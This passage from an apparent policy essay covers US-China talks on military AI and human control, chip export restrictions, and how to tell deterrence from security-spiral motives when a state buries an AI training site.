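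The next official round was due in November. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. News reports up to late November do not describe a completed round.

The presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) says Xi Jinping called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* says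 no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement.

If both governments kept to that agreement, it would limit how AI could start a war, but a human could still order an attack on a data center. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent remotely in other countries. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. A Chinese planner could take the new rules as a reason to protect the chips China already has.

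Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September summit's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship allows.

### Which facts would favor each reading?

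The deterrence reading would fit a state that began burying a very large training site before anyone had threatened its data centers, while leaving its banks' and ministries' computers exposed. It would fit better if the state concealed the site's purpose and refused inspections that its rival had already accepted at home. Evidence that the site was meant for a recursion would support this reading most strongly. Even then, the state might be racing out of fear that its rival would achieve a recursion first, but the danger to others would be much the same.

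The spiral reading would fit a state that hardened its sites after attacks or explicit threats, protected ordinary services too, and announced what it was building. The case for this reading would be much stronger if the state accepted inspectors once their findings could no longer help an attacker, or stopped adding protection after its rival had shown restraint for several years.

The first buried American or Chinese training site will probably fit both readings in part. Its owner can cite the data centers bombed in 2026 as a reason for fear, while its rival can argue that the site might protect a lead and so suggests aggression. Without an offer of inspections, burying the site should change the rival's opinion of the owner's aims only slightly.

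The rival's policy will then depend heavily on how much it thinks it could lose. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive advanced AI, a government can risk leaving the site alone while it negotiates access. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right about recursion, even a modest chance that the owner is aggressive could justify firm pressure before the site is finished, unless that pressure is likely to start a war or speed up the race.
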